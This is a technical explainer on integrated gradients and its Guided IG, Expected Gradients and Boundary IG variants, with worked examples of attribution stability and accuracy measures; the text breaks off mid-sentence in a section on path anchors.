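# Guided, Expected and Boundary Integrated Gradients: How Path and Baseline Choices Affect the Stability of Attributions

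## Integrated gradients: what the method computes

Integrated gradients (IG) is a feature attribution method, used to explain single predictions of a neural network. Given a trained model, one input and one output score, such a method assigns each input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents how much the feature contributed to the score. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a medical record. The score is usually for one class and is either a probability or a logit, the raw value from which the network's last step computes probabilities. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score. For images, people usually plot the attributions as a heat map.

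*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG and tested it on image, text and chemistry models, partly to debug them. One network sorted questions by the kind of answer required. IG gave weight to the sensible cue "how many" when the network predicted a numeric answer, but also to the irrelevant name "charles" when it predicted yes or no. In a chemistry model, atoms bonded to different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a fault in the network's architecture.

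Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still describe IG as the most widely used method of its type. However, its maps are often noisy and change with the choice of reference input. Guided IG, Expected Gradients and Boundary IG were designed to address these problems. Guided IG changes the path from the reference input to the input being explained, while Expected Gradients and Boundary IG change the reference input.

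### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

In a linear model such as $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value. A neural network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when only feature $i$ changes slightly. An obvious method is therefore to use the partial derivatives at the input as the attributions.

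This breaks down when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

This function equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Between a starting point of $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since $x$ is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit. This is called saturation. In a saturated region, the output has levelled off, so local slopes carry little information about which features mattered.

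Image classifiers saturate too. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, faded photographs in from a blank image and tracked the logit of the correct class. For Inception-v3, averaged over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the logit had made 90% of its total rise when the fade was 28% complete. The plain gradient method takes the gradient at the finished photograph, far into the range where the logit is flat.

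Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the input. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

### The formula

With many features, IG does the same thing for each of them at once:

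$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain and $x'$ is the baseline, where the path starts, which should represent missing information. For images, the original paper uses a black image. The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies on the straight line between the two, moving from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The IG attribution is this average slope multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, the distance feature $i$ travels from baseline to input, so a feature with the same value in both always gets zero.

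The straight line is one route among many. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The general path integral is

$$\phi_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) \cdot \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha,$$

where the second factor is the speed at which feature $i$ moves at that moment. On a straight line every feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so this factor comes out of the integral and leaves the IG formula.

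By the chain rule, the attributions of all features sum to the integral of the rate at which $f$ changes along the path, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$. The total therefore depends only on the two endpoints. The choice of path changes how this total is divided among the features, so each path gives a different attribution method.

IG recovers the credit that the plain gradient misses, but a good part of a typical IG map still comes from the saturated section of the path, where the output barely changes. Miglani and colleagues split the integral at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise. The attributions from the remaining, flat part must add up to only 10% of the change in output, but for Inception-v3 their overall magnitude (the $\ell_2$ norm) was about 2.5 times that of the attributions from the rise. This is possible because a function can be flat along the path and steep in other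 directions. Large positive contributions from some pixels then cancel large negative ones from others in the sum, but all of them remain visible in the map. The full IG map also resembled the map from the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88) more closely than the map from the rise (0.63).

### Five properties

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to compare with. If a map looks odd, the method may be at fault, or the model may really depend on odd things. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could reliably separate these cases, so they argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have. Five of them matter here:

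- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
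- **Dummy:** a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero (the original paper calls this Sensitivity(b)).
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their internals are built.

IG has all five properties. Any method that fixes its path without reference to the model also has them, except possibly symmetry. The original argument for the straight line was that it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

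That argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Sundararajan and colleagues themselves point out, averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms and still give different attributions from IG. Their example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. Switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, in both possible orders, and averaging the results gives each feature 1/2, and it is hard to call either answer wrong. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) also reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers four other sets of axioms that do single out IG within a class of methods.

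### A running example

A function of two variables is enough to follow all of this by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad \text{baseline } (0,0), \qquad \text{input } (1,1).$$

The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1. The example is useful because this increase comes entirely from the interaction between the features. Changing only one of them from its baseline value leaves the product at 0.

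The partial derivatives are $\partial f/\partial x_1 = x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = x_1$. At the input both equal 1, so the plain gradient gives $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2 and hands out twice the available credit. For IG, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both slopes equal $\alpha$ there, and both features travel a distance of 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1 \times \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5.$$

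The attributions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and they sum to 1, as completeness requires. They are equal, as symmetry requires.

Now bend the path. Let $x_2$ lag behind $x_1$ by following $\gamma(\alpha) = (\alpha, \alpha^2)$, which has the same two endpoints. Feature 1 moves at speed 1 and meets the slope $\alpha^2$; feature 2 moves at speed $2\alpha$ and meets the slope $\alpha$:

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

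The attributions still sum to 1, but the feature that changes later now gets twice as much as the one that changes earlier, even though the function is symmetric in the two features.

Moving the baseline has an even larger effect. Sarpong and Commey, who use the same product as an illustration, start the straight line at $(1, 0)$ instead. Only $x_2$ changes along this line, so IG returns $(0, 1)$. The share of credit given to $x_1$ falls from half to none, although the model and the input are the same. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but in practice a reader of a heat map seldom knows which baseline was used.

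### Computing the integral

A real network has no integral that one can solve on paper, so software replaces it with a sum. It cuts the line into $m$ equal steps, evaluates the gradient at the end of each step and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This approximation is a Riemann sum. Each step requires one gradient computation, and because all the points are known in advance, a computer can process many of them in parallel.

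Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 steps, which in their experience brings the result within 5% of the integral. In the running example, the sum for each feature with $m$ steps is $(m+1)/2m$. One step gives 1 for each feature, the same as the plain gradient. Twenty steps give 0.525 each and a total of 1.05, which is 5% too high, and 300 steps give a total of about 1.003.

The range of 20 to 300 steps is best treated as a starting point, because networks whose outputs curve more sharply need more. The original paper used between 100 and 1,000 steps for a translation model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) used 500 for an image classifier, and *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

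Completeness provides a test of whether $m$ is large enough. If the sum of the computed attributions is far from $f(x) - f(x')$, $m$ is too small. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) includes a proof that this gap equals the numerical integration error in the total attribution. A small gap is weaker evidence that $m$ is large enough, because errors in individual features can cancel. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with the same baseline and input as before, the exact attributions are $(1, -1)$. A single step gives $(2, -2)$, which is wrong by a factor of two for both features but still has the correct sum of 0. A more careful test is to double $m$ and check whether the individual attributions change.

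### The two open choices

More steps bring the sum closer to the integral, but whether that integral is the right one to compute depends on the path and baseline the user chooses. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. They warn against using an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to alter the model's prediction, because artefacts of its construction could appear in the attributions.

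*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) proposes Guided IG, which keeps the baseline but changes the path, moving only the features with the smallest absolute gradients at each step. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) presents Expected Gradients, which keeps straight paths but averages IG over many baselines from a reference distribution, usually the training data. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) presents Boundary IG, which also keeps the straight path but uses the nearest point at which the predicted class changes as the baseline. This baseline is an adversarial example of the kind that the original IG paper advised against.

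## What counts as an accurate and a stable attribution

Papers that propose a variant of IG usually claim that its attribution maps are less noisy, more stable or more accurate than those of IG. These claims are hard to compare because "noise" and "instability" refer to at least five different problems, and each test of accuracy uses a different substitute for the correct attributions, which are unknown.

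### Five kinds of instability

*Noise within a map* is a scatter of strong scores over pixels that seem unrelated to the object, such as speckles on the wall behind a dog. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) estimates it with a small filter that gives zero where the scores are even or change at a constant rate, and a large value at an isolated speckle. But a speckle is not always an error, because if the wall does affect the network's output, a correct map has to show it. The filter gives a large value in both cases.

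*Integration error* comes from taking too few steps along the path. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, a single step gave each feature an attribution of 1 instead of 0.5.

*Baseline dependence* means that the map for the same model and input changes when the path starts from a different baseline. Wang and colleagues show this with photographs of dogs and black or white baselines. More of the dog's pixels received credit when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and credit shifted to the background when the colours matched.

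*Input sensitivity* is how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, either at random or in a way chosen to disrupt the map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for a disruptive change to a photograph that a network classified as a bull mastiff. The altered photograph looked almost identical and the class probability differed by only 0.0001 (0.7308 against 0.7307), but the plain gradient map looked very different.

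*Sampling variation* affects methods that use random draws, so two runs on the same input can give different maps. Suppose that the baseline in the running example is $(0,0)$ or $(1,0)$ with equal probability. The IG attributions for these baselines, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, average to $(0.25, 0.75)$, which is the exact Expected Gradients result. A single draw gives one of these two attributions instead of the average. With 100 draws, the estimate for $x_1$ still has a standard error of 0.025.

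This example also shows how a method can improve one kind of stability and worsen another. Averaging over baselines means the user doesn't have to rely on a single baseline, but it introduces sampling variation, which IG with a fixed baseline does not have. Similarly, SmoothGrad, a common add-on that averages attributions over many noisy copies of the input, lowers input sensitivity but makes the maps depend on the random noise drawn.

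### Measures of stability

Most formal measures of stability are about input sensitivity. Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector of attributions at the input $x$, and $z$ for a slightly changed copy of $x$. *Maximum sensitivity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define, is the largest change in the attributions that any small change of the input can cause:

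$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|z - x\| \le r} \|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\|.$$

The *local Lipschitz* measure, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed for explanations, divides the change in the attributions by the change in the input. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, an attribution method is $(\lambda, \delta)$-locally robust at $x$ if

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\| \le \lambda \|z - x\| \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \delta \text{ of } x.$$

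If $\lambda = 3$, the attributions move at most three times as far as the input. For any finite $\lambda$, maximum sensitivity within radius $\delta$ is at most $\lambda\delta$. But a finite maximum sensitivity does not guarantee a finite $\lambda$. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so a gradient map may have no finite $\lambda$ near such a point, even though its maximum sensitivity is finite.

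People who read heat maps often care more about which features rank highest than about exact values. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) therefore uses two measures based on ranking. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's) compares the order of all features in two maps and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features in one map that are also among the top $k$ in the other.

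For a worked case, take a model with three features whose attributions are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The input then moves by a distance of 0.1. Here are two possible new maps:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| New attributions | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Distance from the old map | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Distance divided by input change | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 100% |
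| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% |

For Map A, the attributions change by $(-0.2, 0.2, 0)$, which has length $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$. Two features each move by one rank, so the rank correlation is $1 - 6(1^2 + 1^2)/(3 \cdot 8) = 0.5$. Map B is less stable than Map A by distance measures, even though its ranking does not change. Only Map A would mislead someone who wants to know the most important feature.

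The distance measures also depend on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 100 makes the maximum sensitivity 100 times smaller, though the heat map looks the same. *Relative input stability* corrects for this by dividing the percentage change in the attributions by the percentage change in the input. This correction can change which method counts as more stable. On the ResNet101 network, Myana and colleagues found that Guided IG had less noise within its maps than IG and about half the maximum sensitivity (0.37 against 0.69). But its relative input stability score was almost three times as high, and a higher score means less stable attributions.

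Another variant compares the change in the map with the change in the model's logits. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) calls this output-side stability and finds that it can fall when input-side stability rises. The paper studies adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples to make its predictions resist small changes to the input. After this training, adding random noise to the image changed the maps less. But on all three datasets, the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits. For IG, this score rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on a set of small clothing images, though only from 5.56 to 5.60 on photographs.

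These maxima are hard to compute because nobody can test every possible $z$. Myana and colleagues try 50 random changes per image and keep the worst, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an optimiser to search for bad cases. Both methods give a lower bound on the true maximum, and a random search in a space with thousands of dimensions probably finds a value well below it.

### How a map can change while the prediction does not

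In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues asked whether an adversarial example could change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. They searched for the change to the image, $\delta$, that altered the attribution map the most while keeping the predicted class the same and moving no pixel value by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third moves the scores into a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the attack moved the map's focus from a correctly classified truck to the cloud above it.

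The tests covered plain gradients, IG and a related method called DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. Even randomly moving each pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 top-ranked pixels before and after. Targeted attacks changed the attributions far more. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but its attributions were still vulnerable.

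The random-noise result needs careful interpretation, because 1,000 pixels are a small part of a photograph and many pixels near the cut-off have similar scores. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes altered local pockets of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. Two heat maps can therefore look much alike even when their top-k overlap is low.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. Their algorithm adjusts the image to minimise

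$$\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(z) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the full vector of network outputs and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search protects them. With a few thousand adjustments, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a cat. In another image, the map spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. The attack worked on all six explanation methods they tried, including IG, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was of the order of 0.001.

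The cause, according to both groups, lies largely in the curvature of the network's output surface. On a curved surface, the gradient differs from place to place. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient map never changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues look at the set of inputs that share the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this set. If the set curves sharply, an attacker can move the input along it and change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. In the running example, the points with $x_1x_2 = 1$ lie on a curve, and the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at the point $(1, 1)$ but $(0.5, 2)$ at $(2, 0.5)$. The first feature goes from being as important as the second to a quarter as important, although the output is still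 1. IG from $(0,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ at both points, so integration keeps the attribution stable in this case, but attacks on real networks show that it does not do so in general.

Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that, between two inputs with the same output, the direction of the gradient changes by at most the maximum curvature times the distance along the surface of constant output. A ReLU network has kinks where this curvature is infinite. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the explanation rounds off the kinks, and in their experiments this made manipulation much harder. SmoothGrad had a comparable effect but needed one pass through the network for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

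For IG, Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for a model with one layer, $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, and a fixed baseline $x'$:

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\| \le \Big(\sup|h'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|h''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|\Big)\|z - x\|.$$

The expression in brackets plays the role of $\lambda$. It contains both the slope $h'$ and the curvature $h''$, and the curvature term grows with the distance between the input and the baseline. However, the gradient of a one-layer model always points along $w$, so changing the input can make a gradient map stronger or weaker but cannot move its focus from the truck to the cloud. The focus can only move in a deeper network, where the bound does not apply.

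Curvature also explains why an attacker is so much more effective than random noise. In the same one-layer model, the change in the gradient is proportional to $w \cdot \delta$. With random signs, most of the terms in this sum cancel. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, an attacker can make all the terms add up by matching the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight. If all weights have the same size, the attacker's effect is about $\sqrt{d}$ times that of typical random noise, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this factor is about 390.

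Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network and do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. A gradient map gives the correct slope at the original input and a different, also correct, slope at the altered one.

### Why stability alone is not enough

A method that returns the same map for every input has a maximum sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, and explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues point this out and pair sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness called *infidelity*. It tests whether the attributions predict what happens to the output when somebody removes part of the input:

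$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The random vector $I$ is the part removed, $I \cdot \phi(x)$ is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop. Lower values are better. (When $I$ is a raw change in pixel values, $\phi$ must be an attribution per unit of change, like a gradient. In the running example both features travel a distance of 1, so the distinction disappears.)

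In the running example, removing $x_1$, removing $x_2$ or removing both always reduces the output from 1 to 0. If the three removals are equally likely, the scores are:

| Map | Predicted drops (actual: 1, 1, 1) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Plain gradient (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 0.33 |
| IG (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.17 |
| Best possible (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67, 0.67, 1.33 | 0.11 |

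The perfectly stable constant map has by far the worst infidelity score. The map with the lowest infidelity violates completeness, since its attributions sum to 1.33 while the output changes by 1. If the tester only removed both features together, IG, $(1, 0)$ and any other map that sums to 1 would score a perfect 0. Infidelity therefore depends heavily on which removals the tester chooses.

Some sensitivity is necessary. Under completeness, if the output at $x$ changes and the baseline does not, the attributions must change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every unstable influence, whereas someone trying to learn about the underlying phenomenon wants the features that the model uses consistently.

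Smoothing makes an attribution map more stable, but too much of it makes the map less accurate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz constant of at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise always improves this guarantee, even when it obscures the image. Moderate smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that adding SmoothGrad to IG on ImageNet cut maximum sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48 and infidelity from 0.24 to 0.23. The gain in stability is large, but the gain in faithfulness is so small that it seems safer to conclude only that smoothing did no harm.

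At each step of the path, Myana and colleagues' method divides the change in output among the pixels, and a parameter $\tau$ sets how evenly. As $\tau$ grows, every pixel's share approaches the same value. The limiting map has almost no noise, is very stable and satisfies completeness, but it doesn't show which pixels mattered. In their experiments, the noise score kept improving as $\tau$ increased, while the accuracy scores peaked at about $\tau = 3$ and then fell.

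### Measures of accuracy

Tests of accuracy use either the model's response when pixels are added or removed, or a person's judgement of where the object is, as a substitute for the correct attributions.

*Insertion* and *deletion* score an attribution by how the model responds as pixels are revealed or removed. Insertion starts from an image without information, reveals the pixels from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's confidence in the class along the way. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better. Deletion removes pixels from the full image in the same order, so confidence should fall early and a smaller area is better.

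The *Softmax Information Curve* (SIC), from *XRAI* (2019), refines insertion by starting from a blurred copy of the image and sharpening progressively larger shares of the top-ranked pixels. As *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes it, the horizontal axis shows how much information the partly restored image contains, estimated from its compressed file size. The vertical axis shows the model's probability for the original class as a proportion of its probability on the full image, and the curve plots the median over many images. A larger area under the curve is better. The Accuracy Information Curve replaces the probability with the share of images that the model classifies correctly. Both curves treat the model's behaviour on partly blurred images as the truth, although such images may be unlike the images it was trained on. In the *XRAI* experiments,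 IG scored significantly better with random baselines, or with a black and a white one together, than with a black one alone.

*ROC-AUC against human annotation* treats a person's marking of the relevant pixels as the ground truth. For each threshold on the attribution scores, the ROC curve plots the share of marked pixels above the threshold against the share of unmarked pixels above it. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen marked pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random map scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

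*Localisation in a bounding box* relies on a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object. Wang and colleagues use four scores of this kind:

- **Localization:** the number of pixels with positive attributions inside the box, divided by the number of pixels that are in the box, have a positive attribution, or both.
- **Energy game:** the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
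- **Positive percentage:** the positive attribution inside the box as a share of the total absolute attribution there.
- **Concentration:** a score that is higher when the strong attributions inside the box lie close to their centre of mass.

The same map can do better on some of these scores than on others. For example, an image of four pixels might have attributions of 0.6 and −0.2 inside the box and 0.3 and 0.1 outside it. Localization is then $1/4 = 0.25$, the energy game gives $0.6/1.0 = 0.6$ and positive percentage gives $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. With the box as the annotation, ROC-AUC is 0.5, the same as for a random map, because the pixel with 0.6 has a higher attribution than both outside pixels and the pixel with −0.2 has a lower one than both.

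Insertion, deletion, the information curves and ROC-AUC use only the order of the attribution scores, so noise that leaves the order intact doesn't affect them. The box scores do depend on the size or sign of the attributions, but like ROC-AUC they compare the attributions with a person's marking of where the object is, which may differ from what the model used. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a map that correctly highlights the water scores badly on these measures.

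## Guided IG: choosing the path by the model's gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute much of the noise in IG maps to the straight-line path. It passes through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, and IG adds these gradients to the map. Other researchers had blamed a poor choice of baseline, too few integration steps or the curvature of the network's output surface, and Kapishnikov and colleagues agree that the shape of the surface matters. To reduce the noise that comes from the path, Guided IG uses the model's gradients to choose a different one.

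### Stray gradients on the straight line

Kapishnikov and colleagues begin with the flat part of the path, where large contributions cancel in the total but stay visible in the map. For an example image, they plotted the slope of the output along the path and the size of the full gradient. From about 30% of the way along, the output hardly changed, but the gradient stayed large. They observed that the norm of the gradient was about ten times that of its component along the path. A large gradient at a point on the path also means that some images just off the path have much higher scores and others have much lower ones.

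These stray gradients would mostly cancel in the integral if they pointed in unrelated directions at different steps. To check this, the researchers used a photograph of a house finch and compared the gradients at 10%, 50% and 90% of the way along the path with those at all other steps. The gradients tended to correlate, so an irrelevant pixel can accumulate attribution of the same sign over successive steps.

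A small function shows how badly this can go wrong:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 6x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2, \qquad \text{baseline } (0,0), \qquad \text{input } (1,1).$$

The output is 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and 1 when $x_1 = 1$, whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_2$ makes no difference at either end. In between, the slope for $x_2$ is $6x_1(1-x_1)$, which rises to 1.5. Along the straight line, IG therefore gives $x_2$ an attribution of $\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$, which is the entire change in output, and gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.

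### The noise objective and the greedy path

Kapishnikov and colleagues define the noise on a path $\gamma$ as the total credit that features gain or lose along the way, without letting gains and losses cancel:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i} \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) \cdot \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} \right| d\alpha.$$

By completeness, this total can't be smaller than $|f(x) - f(x')|$. The ideal path would minimise it, but finding that path requires knowing the network's output everywhere in input space. Guided IG instead makes a greedy choice at each step and moves the features that are cheapest to move right now. For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm works as follows:

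1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
2. Set aside every feature that has already reached its value in the input.
3. Among the rest, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move the selected features towards their input values, all by the same fraction of their remaining distance, until the step has covered $1/T$ of the total distance between baseline and input. (Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences over all features.)
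5. If the selected features reach their input values before the step is complete, select the next 10% from the same gradient and continue.
6. Add to each moved feature's attribution its partial derivative multiplied by the distance it has just moved.
7. Repeat until every feature matches the input.

The researchers used 200 steps. In the exact version of the method, only the feature with the smallest gradient moves at any moment, or several features if they tie. Using more steps and selecting a smaller fraction of features bring the result closer to that version.

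In the example $g$, the slopes at the baseline are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. The slope for $x_2$ stays at 0 while $x_1 = 0$, so $x_2$ reaches its final value without receiving any attribution. Guided IG then moves $x_1$, which receives the whole change of 1. The result is $(1, 0)$, where IG returned $(0, 1)$, and this is the correction that Guided IG's designers intended.

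However, the greedy rule does not reliably minimise the noise objective, because moving a feature with a small partial derivative first can make the partial derivatives of later features larger. In the same example, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ is 2.64 on the straight line and 3.08 on the Guided IG path. Moving $x_1$ first would have reduced it to 1, the lowest possible value.

A Guided IG path is usually longer than the straight line because features change at different times instead of all together. Its Euclidean length can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times that of the straight line, where $N$ is the number of features. The sum of the absolute changes is the same for both paths because no feature moves away from its target.

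Guided IG is also slower than IG because each point on its path depends on the gradient at the previous point, so the steps for a single image must run one after another. Users can still process several images at once.

### Why the last features to move collect the credit

Take the running function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, but move the input to $(2,1)$, where the output is 2. On the straight line $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, the slopes are $\alpha$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha$ for $x_2$. The distances are 2 and 1, so IG gives

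$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.$$

For Guided IG, both slopes are 0 at the baseline, so the two features tie and start to move together. As soon as they have moved, $x_1$ is twice as large as $x_2$. Since the slope for each feature equals the value of the other, $x_1$ now has the smaller slope and moves alone. With six steps, the algorithm runs like this:

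| Step | Slopes at the start | Features moved | New point | Credit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | both | (0.33, 0.17) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.17, 0.33) | $x_1$ | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.08, 0) |
| 3 | (0.17, 0.83) | $x_1$ | (1.33, 0.17) | (0.08, 0) |
| 4 | (0.17, 1.33) | $x_1$ | (1.83, 0.17) | (0.08, 0) |
| 5 | (0.17, 1.83) | $x_1$, then $x_2$ | (2, 0.5) | (0.03, 0.61) |
| 6 | (0.5, 2) | $x_2$ | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

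The totals are $(0.28, 1.61)$, which sum to 1.89 instead of 2 because six steps are too few. With 200 steps the result is $(0.01, 1.99)$, and the exact answer is $(0, 2)$. Feature 1 makes its entire change while its slope is practically zero. Feature 2 changes when $x_1$ is already 2, so it receives all the attribution.

Nothing in the model justifies this split. The output needs both features equally, and if $x_2$ had moved first the attributions would have been $(2, 0)$. The split even depends on the units. Suppose that somebody records $x_1$ in units twice as large, so that its value at the input is 1 and the function becomes $2x_1x_2$. The two slopes are then equal at every point of the path, both features move together and Guided IG returns $(1, 1)$. IG returns $(1, 1)$ in either unit. Pixels share a common scale, so this matters less for images, but a table with columns for age and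 income has no natural common scale. (Ties like this one also make Guided IG jump between very different answers for nearly identical inputs, as a later section explains.)

The same mechanism operates in photographs. Pixels whose gradients are small near the baseline move early, and they receive little credit because credit is slope times distance. By completeness, the attributions must sum to the total change in the output, so the remaining pixels receive almost all of it. Part of the concentrated look of a Guided IG map therefore comes from how the path is constructed, and would appear even if the model used the early pixels just as much. The order in which pixels move depends on the model's gradients, so it carries some information about the model, but a sharper map is not in itself evidence of a more accurate one.

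### Anchors

Unrestricted paths can wander far from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues give two reasons for staying near it. A path that strays is more likely to cross inputs that look nothing like the training data, and a shorter path is cheaper to approximate numerically. They add a penalty to the objective,

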